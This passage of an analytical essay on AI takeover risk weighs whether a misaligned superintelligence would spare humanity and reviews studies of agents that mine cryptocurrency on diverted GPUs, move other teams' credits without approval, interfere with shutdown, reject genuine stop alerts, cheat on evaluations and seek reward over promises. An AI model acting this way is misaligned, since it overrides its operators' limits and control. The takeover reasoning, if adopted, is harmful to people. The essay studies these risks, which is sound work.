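An AI that spared people would probably lose more through delay than through the matter and energy it left them. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would eventually send machines to other galaxies, and the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are still reachable in principle and that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, a loss of roughly three galaxies a year. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, an AI that sets out a month late loses about 25 billion of them. If it left the Sun to humanity forever, it would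 lose one star, the same loss as from a delay of a tenth of a millisecond.

| What the AI gives up | Size of the sacrifice |
|---|---|
| The matter in human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the planets' mass |
| The power that human bodies run on | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| The whole Solar System, forever | 5 × 10⁻²² of the reachable stars |
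| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe |
| One year's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe |

Keeping people alive would delay the AI's expansion because very fast industrial growth on Earth would make the planet uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. The AI would have to slow down, build elsewhere or first move everyone into shelters. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. In the comments, he estimates that preserving Earth itself would delay it by less than three years, and probably less than one. Even a three-year delay would lose the AI less than a billionth of the reachable universe.

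These figures are for an AI that cares as much about the distant future as about the present. If it discounted the future by 1% a year, a month's delay would reduce what it could hope to achieve by about 0.08%, some 50 million times the loss in the table.

### Would an indifferent AI pay even a tiny price?

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that places no value on people would not spare them just because doing so takes few resources. Such an AI will take the biosphere as well as the Sun if burning the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. If the AI encloses the Sun, Earth freezes and people die, even if the AI does nothing to them directly.

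Soares adds another motive for an AI to kill people. Those who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might become a serious rival to the first. He expects killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares should put numbers on these gains. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by roughly a month. If the gain is that small, even a very slight preference about people, for or against them, would outweigh it. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that societies spend far more than that on protecting nature and not killing people they mostly don't care about. He thinks an AI could easily pick up a little concern for the civilisation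 that created it.

As for rivals, Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggests giving every person several superintelligent guards, which would take few resources compared with feeding the person. But a risk that small can still matter to an AI with cosmic ambitions. By Ord's figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad as a five-year delay, which is 60 times the month that Christiano allows for sparing people. The risk of a rival could therefore account for most of the AI's expected loss from sparing people, though the total would still be only about a billionth of what it stands to gain.

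The economist Joshua Gans doubts that people would pose a threat that an AI needed to remove. He observes that AI is so valuable to people that they are not slowing its development, and he infers that they would not threaten a superintelligence they found valuable either. That may be right about an AI that serves people well, but a misaligned AI that was taking their land and energy would be worth much less to them. The value of AI also gives people a reason to keep building new ones, which Soares expects an existing AI to see as a threat.

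Yudkowsky defends Soares's conclusion with an analogy. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, has about $170 billion, and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that is about $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that does not mean he will send it to you. If he gave $77 each to random causes, his fortune would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more possible causes than that. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault would pay if he wanted to, but argues that his desire to pay matters far more than his wealth.

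Christiano can agree with this, since he also thinks the outcome depends on what the AI wants. The disagreement is about how likely the AI is to want people alive. The analogy makes that seem less likely than it may be, because it compares humanity to a stranger. Arnault would be more likely to send $77 to the town where he grew up, and an AI trained on human writing would know humanity at least as well as he knows that town, though that doesn't mean it would care about people.

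Soares replied to Christiano that his own essay was meant only to explain why an utterly indifferent AI would kill people, and that he has separate reasons for expecting indifference. He also considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he does not count as sparing us. People who decided to preserve nature might similarly redesign it to their taste.

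### Two kinds of slight concern

Even an AI that cares about actual people might not spare them. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches instead of spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a living humanity to a dead one, other things being equal, but still prefer an extra galaxy to human survival.

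Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, a willingness to use some small fraction of one's resources to help people, however large those resources become. Suppose an AI that controls only the Solar System would give up a billionth of it to keep people alive, and then learns that it can reach 20 billion galaxies. If it would still give up a billionth of the total, that is now 20 galaxies, far more than the quarter of a galaxy it would lose by delaying a month. If it would still give up only a billionth of one Solar System, the loss from the delay is far more than it will accept, and people die.

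A reader of Redwood Research's version of the notes gives the example of an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses for its own purposes. The reader thinks this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing everyone. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion units, the value of eight million stars, so it would certainly give up the Solar System to spare them. But if delay loses it three galaxies a year, it loses eight million stars in about 14 minutes, so it would not wait a month.

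Greenblatt thinks the more generous kind of concern is natural enough, because people have it. He says that even fairly committed utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter who wrote about peaches agrees that people and committees often behave this way, but does not expect it of an AI trained by reinforcement learning. Neither has evidence about superintelligences. The argument that sparing people would use only a billionth of an AI's resources is therefore reassuring only if the AI judges a loss as a share of its total.

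### How many people would die in a takeover?

Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he does not expect the AI's desire for their resources to be the main cause. He is more worried about war between AIs. If one AI expands a few days faster, AIs as a whole gain almost nothing, but that AI may take a much larger share from its rivals. People would be in the way when speed mattered most. A relatively weak AI might also kill people because it had no other way to control them, and an AI might dislike people or want Earth in particular for a giant data centre.

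In his notes, Greenblatt uses similar considerations to estimate probabilities. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. He also counts people as dead if the AIs transform them, or upload them (copy their minds into computers), in a way those people would reject on reflection.

He thinks industrial expansion is the most likely cause of extinction. He gives a roughly 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive and, if they did, a 20% chance that it would not be enough. It might fail because the AIs were impatient, were racing each other, or never acted on such a minor concern. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After adjusting for AIs that care a lot about people and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a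 large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

An active wish to kill or transform people adds perhaps an 8% chance of mass death and a 4% chance of extinction. Finally, if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, he guesses that the struggle for power kills 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The three chances of extinction combine to about 23%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll is around half of humanity.

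Commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%. After debating the notes, he raised his estimate that industrial expansion would kill most people from 25% to about 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. If that last figure covers only industrial expansion, his other figures would put the total chance of extinction at about 32%.

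Much of his optimism depends on trade with outsiders. He thinks AIs in our position might meet alien civilisations willing to trade for humanity's survival. They might also engage in acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate each do what the other would want because they predict the other will do the same. In his later comments, he gives a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on people. He gives a 75% chance that trade would give them reason to spend that much, assuming they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

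Another commenter notes that some buyers might instead want humanity frozen in its original state, as a museum piece, and that an AI could find many more customers for stored copies of people than for living ones. The reader who proposed the 1,000-unit star puts the chance that an AI would have any of these motives at no more than 10–15%. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12% and keep his 20% chance of failure, a small motive would lead the AI to spare people in only about one takeover in ten.

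People also disagree about whether an AI would kill many people while taking power. One commenter expects that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would fear missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that releasing an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replies that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that mass killing can provoke a dangerous response when the AI could instead gain power quietly. The comparison with coups is weak because most coup leaders need a population to govern, whereas an AI would not.

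In the break-even formula, the probability of takeover therefore differs from the probability of extinction. If the probability of takeover were 10%, Greenblatt's original figures would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction and about 400 million deaths on average. The loss *L* would also depend on how bad it is to survive without control.

### What comparative advantage promises

People might not need an AI's kindness or an alien's money to be spared if the AI could gain from trading with them. Economists have a well-known reason to think it could. By the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

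Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. Suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they exchange 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both get what they wanted, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

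Sylvania gains from trade even though it is slower at both jobs, and people might gain from trading with a superintelligence for the same reason. However, the example assumes that the Sylvanians have land and enough to eat, and it leaves out Freedonia's option of taking the land. If Freedonian workers moved in and were as fast there as at home, they would make Sylvania's 45 hot dogs in 27 hours instead of 45 hours.

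The law of comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. Suppose a machine can do a person's daily work for $2 of computing and electricity. An employer who can rent the machine will not pay the person more than $2 a day. If food and shelter cost $5 a day, the person can trade to everyone's benefit and still starve. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which, once AGI can perform any human task, wages converge to the cost of the computing power that would replicate the work.

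The wage would not have to be low. Tasks that people find effortless, such as walking and handling objects, often take enormous amounts of computation, which is known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that if such physical tasks are essential and take enough computation to automate, people could keep doing them for a long time. They could do so indefinitely only if automating those tasks took infinite computation or the supply of computing power was limited. An AI that kept building computers would eventually remove that limit.

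When cars arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, but for many of them that work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. Soares notes that the horse population fell dramatically, and that we keep the remaining horses mostly because we like them. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with the example of selling Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault would have to value the biscuit that highly and also be unable to buy one for less elsewhere.

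### Thompson's model of a predatory AI

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) thinks self-interest could restrain even a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. In his model, the AI wants to make paperclips, and people own the zinc it needs, which it can buy or steal. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

At first a government can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or cutting off its electricity. The AI gains more from theft than from trade, but more from trade than from stealing and being punished. The government will carry out the punishment only if doing so leaves people better off than putting up with the theft. The AI can foresee whether the government will punish it, so it trades if it expects punishment and steals otherwise.

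In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control other territories. People whose AI takes everything can move to a territory where they lose less. An AI that thinks ahead will take only part of what they produce, so that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

In the third case, people have nowhere to go, because one AI rules everywhere or the AIs collude. Thompson borrows an argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who compared rulers with bandits. A ruler who expects to collect from the same people every year does better by taxing them than by ruining them, because ruined people produce little. Suppose the AI can either seize 100 units this year and get only 10 a year afterwards, or collect 30 a year in tax. Let δ be the present value of one unit received next year. Taxing is worth 30/(1 − δ), and seizing is worth 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Taxing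 is worth more when δ is above 7/9, or about 0.78. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and seizing 190.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that it may be a mistake to design AIs to care only about the short term, which other researchers have proposed as a way to make AIs less likely to seek power. Greenblatt similarly argues that an impatient AI has less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal. These views are compatible, because impatience could make a takeover less likely but more brutal if it happened.

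In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything from people. They can still protect themselves by producing no more than they need to live, which leaves little to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance, and Thompson says it will if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. If buying zinc is worth 20 units to the AI and ignoring people is worth 15, it pays in advance as long as it values a unit on delivery at 0.75 units now or more. Thompson took the idea from a study of bandits and producers in precolonial Africa.

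Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, requires three conditions at once: people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. People may still fare badly if one of these is missing. He accepts that a patient AI might enslave them, and argues only that it would then give them food, education and medical care as far as this raised their output.

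### When the land is worth more than the people

Every case in the model after the first depends on the AI wanting what people produce. When the monopolist seizes everything, its only later income is what the ruined population can still make. The model does not include the option of removing the people and using their land, energy and materials directly.

Adding that option can reverse the result. Suppose that without people the AI could earn 50 units a year from the same resources, compared with 30 in tax, but that it loses 100 units in the first year by removing them and earns nothing until the next. Removal is then worth −100 + 50δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the value of taxing whenever δ is above about 0.87. With the earlier figures for seizing and taxing, the AI would seize everything if δ was below about 0.78, collect taxes if it was between 0.78 and 0.87, and remove the people if it was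 above that. A patient AI spares people in Thompson's version because its future income depends on them, whereas here it removes them because it would eventually earn more without them.

The worst outcome can therefore happen even with a far-sighted AI, if the resources people use are worth more to it than what they produce. Threatening to stop producing would not help people either, because the AI could do without their output.

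Thompson's reason to expect human output to be worth having is comparative advantage. Even if the AI could make zinc more efficiently than people, its processing power might be better used for designing nanomachines or interstellar engineering, so it would leave the zinc to people. This argument works if people and the AI's own mind are the only possible producers, but a superintelligence could also build a simple mining robot, and people would have to compete with it. Soares describes the extreme case, in which the AI can rearrange people's atoms into better trading partners.

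Whether people's work could be worth more to an AI than the resources it leaves them depends heavily on how much it has to leave. Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 22 megawatts per person. If solar panels turned a fifth of that into electricity, and it sold for five cents per kilowatt-hour, each person's share would be worth about $220 an hour, day and night. World output is about $100 trillion a year, or about $1.40 per person per hour. At today's prices, people's share of the sunlight would be worth about 150 times what they produce. Prices would be very different in a world run by a superintelligence, where both energy and human work might be far cheaper.

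Keeping people in compact shelters looks much cheaper. The 100 watts a human body uses would cost about $44 a year at the same price. Even if growing food took a hundred times as much energy, it would cost about $4,400, well below the $12,500 that the average person produces. So trade could plausibly pay for people's upkeep as long as machines cost more than people for some kinds of work, but it would be much less likely to pay for leaving them the Earth.

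Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, as a factory might pollute a river. He suggests that people could bribe it to be more careful, and that they would try harder if the harm were greater. But a bribe would work only if they had something the AI wanted, and this AI wants nothing they have except perhaps the resources that keep them alive.

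His rival AIs would not always protect people either. They do so when they compete for human output, because each has a reason to treat workers better than the others do. In Christiano's scenario they compete for resources and speed, and people die as a result. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that the colonial powers constantly fought each other while they conquered everyone else. AIs could also agree to divide the world among themselves and leave people out of the negotiations.

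Trade is most likely to protect people early on, while AIs still depend on them for power stations, repairs and computer chips. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat us kindly because their existence would depend on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines his idea with a model of natural selection. In the model, AIs belong to lineages that share software and hardware, so one fault can disable a whole lineage at once. Helping people uses resources that an AI could otherwise use to copy itself. But if people repair the helpful AIs first, helping works like insurance, and selection can favour lineages that help to some extent.

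The insurance must be worth more to an AI than what it gives up to get it. In a case where people provide only repairs, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours no helpfulness if people are too bad at telling helpful AIs from selfish ones, or, even if people judge perfectly, once AIs are good enough at repairing themselves. A growing number of AIs can also spread people's limited help too thinly. Checking which AIs are helpful takes effort, so people may leave the job to others until nobody does it.

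Selection can also favour AIs that help people somewhat, but not enough for people to survive. But if AIs cannot repair themselves, they become more fragile as the human population shrinks, and under the model's assumptions they never drive people to extinction. That protection ends once AIs can keep themselves running, which in practice would mean having robots that can maintain power stations and chip factories without people.

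## Have AI systems been seen seeking resources they were not given?

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from language models that developers now let work as agents, which run commands, use software and carry out tasks with little supervision. Researchers have seen agents use spare computing power, use another team's budget and take steps to avoid being switched off. The agents took small amounts, usually to finish an assigned task, and none of them harmed people to do it.

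Cheating is weaker evidence for the premise than saving resources for later, because instrumental convergence predicts that agents will acquire things that help with almost any later goal, such as money or processors. An agent that copies the answers to a test gets a better score but nothing it can use afterwards.

### A model that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training ROME, a model for programming and other computer work. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including some that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the alerts recurred over several runs, at times when the model was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the model had started these steps itself, and the team found that it had diverted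 graphics processors (GPUs) from training to mining.

No task included or required mining, and nobody had designed a scenario to tempt the agent, so the incident is better evidence than most experiments. However, it comes from one team's account, which leaves out how often the mining happened, what the agent's reasoning was and what became of the proceeds. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, but does not show what goal the mining served. ROME had learned from about a million public code repositories, so it might have run mining software without any plan for the money.

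METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected other cases. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and took steps to hide something, but it never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR thinks these agents were far from able to keep an unauthorised copy of themselves running if people made a serious effort to shut it down.

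The list cannot show how common such behaviour is. METR picked 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were interesting, and 21 come from documents Anthropic published about its models. A company that published less would have fewer entries.

### How often agents take more than they need

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them a total of 2,800 routine maintenance jobs. Another language model looked for actions that went beyond the job, such as hoarding resources or gaining unnecessary privileges. It flagged 51 jobs, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4% of all jobs. The researchers scored resource acquisition separately, and it averaged 0.87%.

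Azarm and colleagues also warned some agents that low scores would lead to termination. The warning alone did not increase power-seeking, which the judge flagged in 1% of jobs with the warning and 2% of jobs without it. The judge flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers told a model to seek power, so the low rates do not seem to result from a failure to detect power-seeking.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, at 5.6%, but many of its cases look like confusion. It could see the names of upcoming jobs and often started the next one before anyone asked. Models went too far in 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1% of those that took five or fewer. This difference is more worrying than Gemini's rate because real work often takes far more than 20 steps, though confusion may explain part of it too.

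*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models as agents on seven office tasks. In one, a team's cloud budget is too small, and the agent can either request an extension or take a shortcut by moving credits from another team without the required approval. In another, a job needs GPUs before a deadline, and the agent can use its own account or another, with a larger allowance, that nobody assigned to it. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, about 5%.

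The differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report between conditions imply the following counts.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Forbidden | 4 |
| Forbidden, and the agent knows someone is watching | 6 |
| Forbidden, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Forbidden, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Forbidden, and the official route is blocked | 37 |
| Rules are vague | 14 |
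| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

Eighteen of the 86 shortcuts therefore broke no rule. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. The rate rose to 18% when the official route was blocked. Agents took the permitted shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task but only once when it didn't. This supports the idea that agents take resources because the resources are useful, though here the resources were useful only for the task.

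Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the official route to a bigger budget was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The four least affected tasks, including the one about GPUs, accounted for only 13 cases.

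In most cases the agent tried the official route first. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the rules reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users. But their tasks were short, and an agent whose work ends in an hour has little reason to stockpile resources.

Mia Hopman, Jannes Elstner and colleagues looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that nobody assigned, in four realistic settings where an agent could gain resources or protect itself. They found rates near zero, except in one setting where Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 3%. Prompts written to encourage agency could greatly raise the rates, but prompts taken from real products rarely did. Developers have since released more capable models than any in these three studies, so the low rates may be out of date.

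### Games of survival

Contrived scenarios produce much more dramatic results. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where every move uses energy and an agent that runs out dies. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source on the grid. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, but the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

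These percentages and their standard deviations are consistent with six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials. Its attack rate fell to 16.7%, or one in six, when Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. The prompt contained no instruction to survive, but it included killing other agents for their energy among the available actions.

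Masumori and Ikegami see these results as evidence of a genuine survival instinct, but another of their tests does not fit that interpretation well. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that stepping into the zone would be fatal. GPT-4o followed the instruction to fetch the treasure in only a third of trials, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it every time. The models may have learned from human writing how characters behave in such stories, without having a stable wish to survive.

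In *The Energy Society*, a simulation by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), five small models used energy with every word they generated and earned it by answering questions. In one version, they could also sabotage a job so that nobody earned energy from it. Even when the models were told to maximise their own energy, only one ever sabotaged a job, four times in all. This is weak evidence against the premise that AI systems seek resources, because sabotage used energy and brought the saboteur no direct gain. The assigned goal had a large effect on how the models treated each other. When told to maximise the group's energy, they gave energy to others, and some ran out themselves.

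Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents share a fishery that could eventually feed only four. The agents wrote laws and voted on them. Laws that would expel a named member made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those passed. Rehm then put one expulsion law to repeated votes. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the ballot named nobody. Agents that began with a well-stocked treasury proposed almost no expulsions.

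Scarcity can therefore lead models to sacrifice others, but small changes in wording can affect their behavior as much as scarcity does. The models sacrificed other programs in a game, so the results are weak evidence of how they would treat people.

### Resisting shutdown

Instrumental convergence also predicts that agents will try to avoid being switched off. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had a simple task to finish and learned partway through that it was about to be shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the task.

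In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda propose the simpler explanation that the models had conflicting instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

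Azarm and colleagues found a different problem when they sent a security alert during some jobs, with the correct code, telling the agent to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts as suspected fakes, and GPT-5.2 rejected about 40% for the same reason. An agent that rejects genuine alerts is hard to stop whatever its motive, but these rejections are not evidence of a wish to survive, since a cautious employee might also question an unexpected order.

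Models may also protect each other. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI being shut down, and all seven took steps to prevent the shutdown. Instrumental convergence does not obviously explain this, because the other AI's survival did not help complete the assigned task. The models may have been imitating human loyalty, which would make the result poor evidence about resource-seeking.

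### Cheating and the pursuit of reward

There is much more evidence of cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills by having them find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says that AISI examined five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in training.

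In the *SysAdmin* tests, average cheating scores ranged from 0.5% for Grok 4 Fast to 8.9% for GPT-5 mini. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on a hard job after four or five attempts, before the point at which other models began to cheat. This fits Yudkowsky's concern that training for persistence also produces unwanted behaviour.

Cheating shows that a model will break rules to reach a goal, which the premise requires, but most cheating gains the model nothing lasting. Cheating and resource-seeking can overlap, though. AISI once mistakenly set an impossible task, and a model went outside the test environment to try to reach the institute's own systems. Success would have given it access to computers as well as an answer.

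Cheating would be more worrying if it came from a lasting desire for reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of the same version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the program that scores its work, rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a task.

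A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to strengthen this tendency, because pleasing the grader works in many environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simple mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

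These results more directly support the claim that an AI's goals may differ from its makers' than the claim that it will take resources. A reward-seeker could seek resources because controlling the grader would guarantee a high score. Højmark and colleagues warn that one might eventually try to seize the grader, though the models in their experiment only broke promises.

### What would count as evidence?

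The clearest evidence for the premise would be an agent that acquired money or computing power its task didn't need, kept it after the task ended and then used it for something else. The case would be stronger if agents with very different goals did this, because the convergence claim is that such agents would seek the same kinds of resources. It would be stronger still if the behaviour became more common as models became more capable. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a useful comparison between how models respond to chances to gain power when they have no task and whether they seek power to complete one.

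To support the claim that an AI would disempower people, evidence must also show that an agent would accept serious harm to people to achieve its goal. *ConflictBench* (2026) includes scenarios in which an agent's task competes with human welfare for a limited resource. An agent's choice in a scripted scenario is only a rough guide to what it would do if real people were at risk.

Capable agents would provide evidence against the premise if they worked for weeks with useful resources within easy reach, believed that nobody was watching and still left the resources alone. The hard part is getting them to believe that nobody is watching. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning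 it. An AI that would seize resources only if it expected to get away with it would behave well in any test where it expected to be caught.

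## How likely is the catastrophe, and can the estimates be relied on?

Tests of today's agents cannot determine the probability of catastrophe, *p*, because nobody knows how well the results apply to far more capable systems. Most published values of *p* therefore come from asking people for estimates. These range from below 0.01% to above 99%, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

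### What AI researchers said in 2023

The best-known figures come from Grace and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among outcomes for humanity ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was their example of an extremely bad outcome. They also asked most respondents one of three more specific questions, chosen at random.

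| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | not given |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |

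The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Which average is used can change the sign of the expected payoff. If the loss is nine times the benefit *B*, the break-even probability is 10%. The median answer to the second question then gives a payoff of +0.5*B*, and the mean gives −0.62*B*. Someone who trusted every respondent equally would use the mean.

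None of these questions separates extinction from disempowerment, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the 14.4% as an extinction risk. If the whole 14.4% were the risk of an AI takeover, and Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, the risk of extinction would be under 4%.

The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the last outcome in the table cannot be more likely than the second. But respondents gave it a higher probability on average, and chance would rarely produce such a gap in samples this large. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Wording can have a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the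 researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events.

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 97% of respondents answered one type of question that mentioned extinction and 95% answered the other, so critics who suspect that only a handful did are wrong.

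Being an AI researcher does not make someone an expert on this risk. Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that many skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. That might mean the arguments are convincing, or that worried people spend more time on them. Organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, so this figure mostly shows how much estimates depend on who is asked.

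### Newer forecasts

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

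| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid scenario comes closest to what the break-even formula requires, because it assumes that people have built AGI. The outcome still doesn't quite fit, because it includes the death of 900 million people as well as extinction, and it leaves out a takeover that kills few people. Someone deciding between rapid and slow progress should count only the eight percentage points that rapid progress adds by 2100, not the whole 10%.

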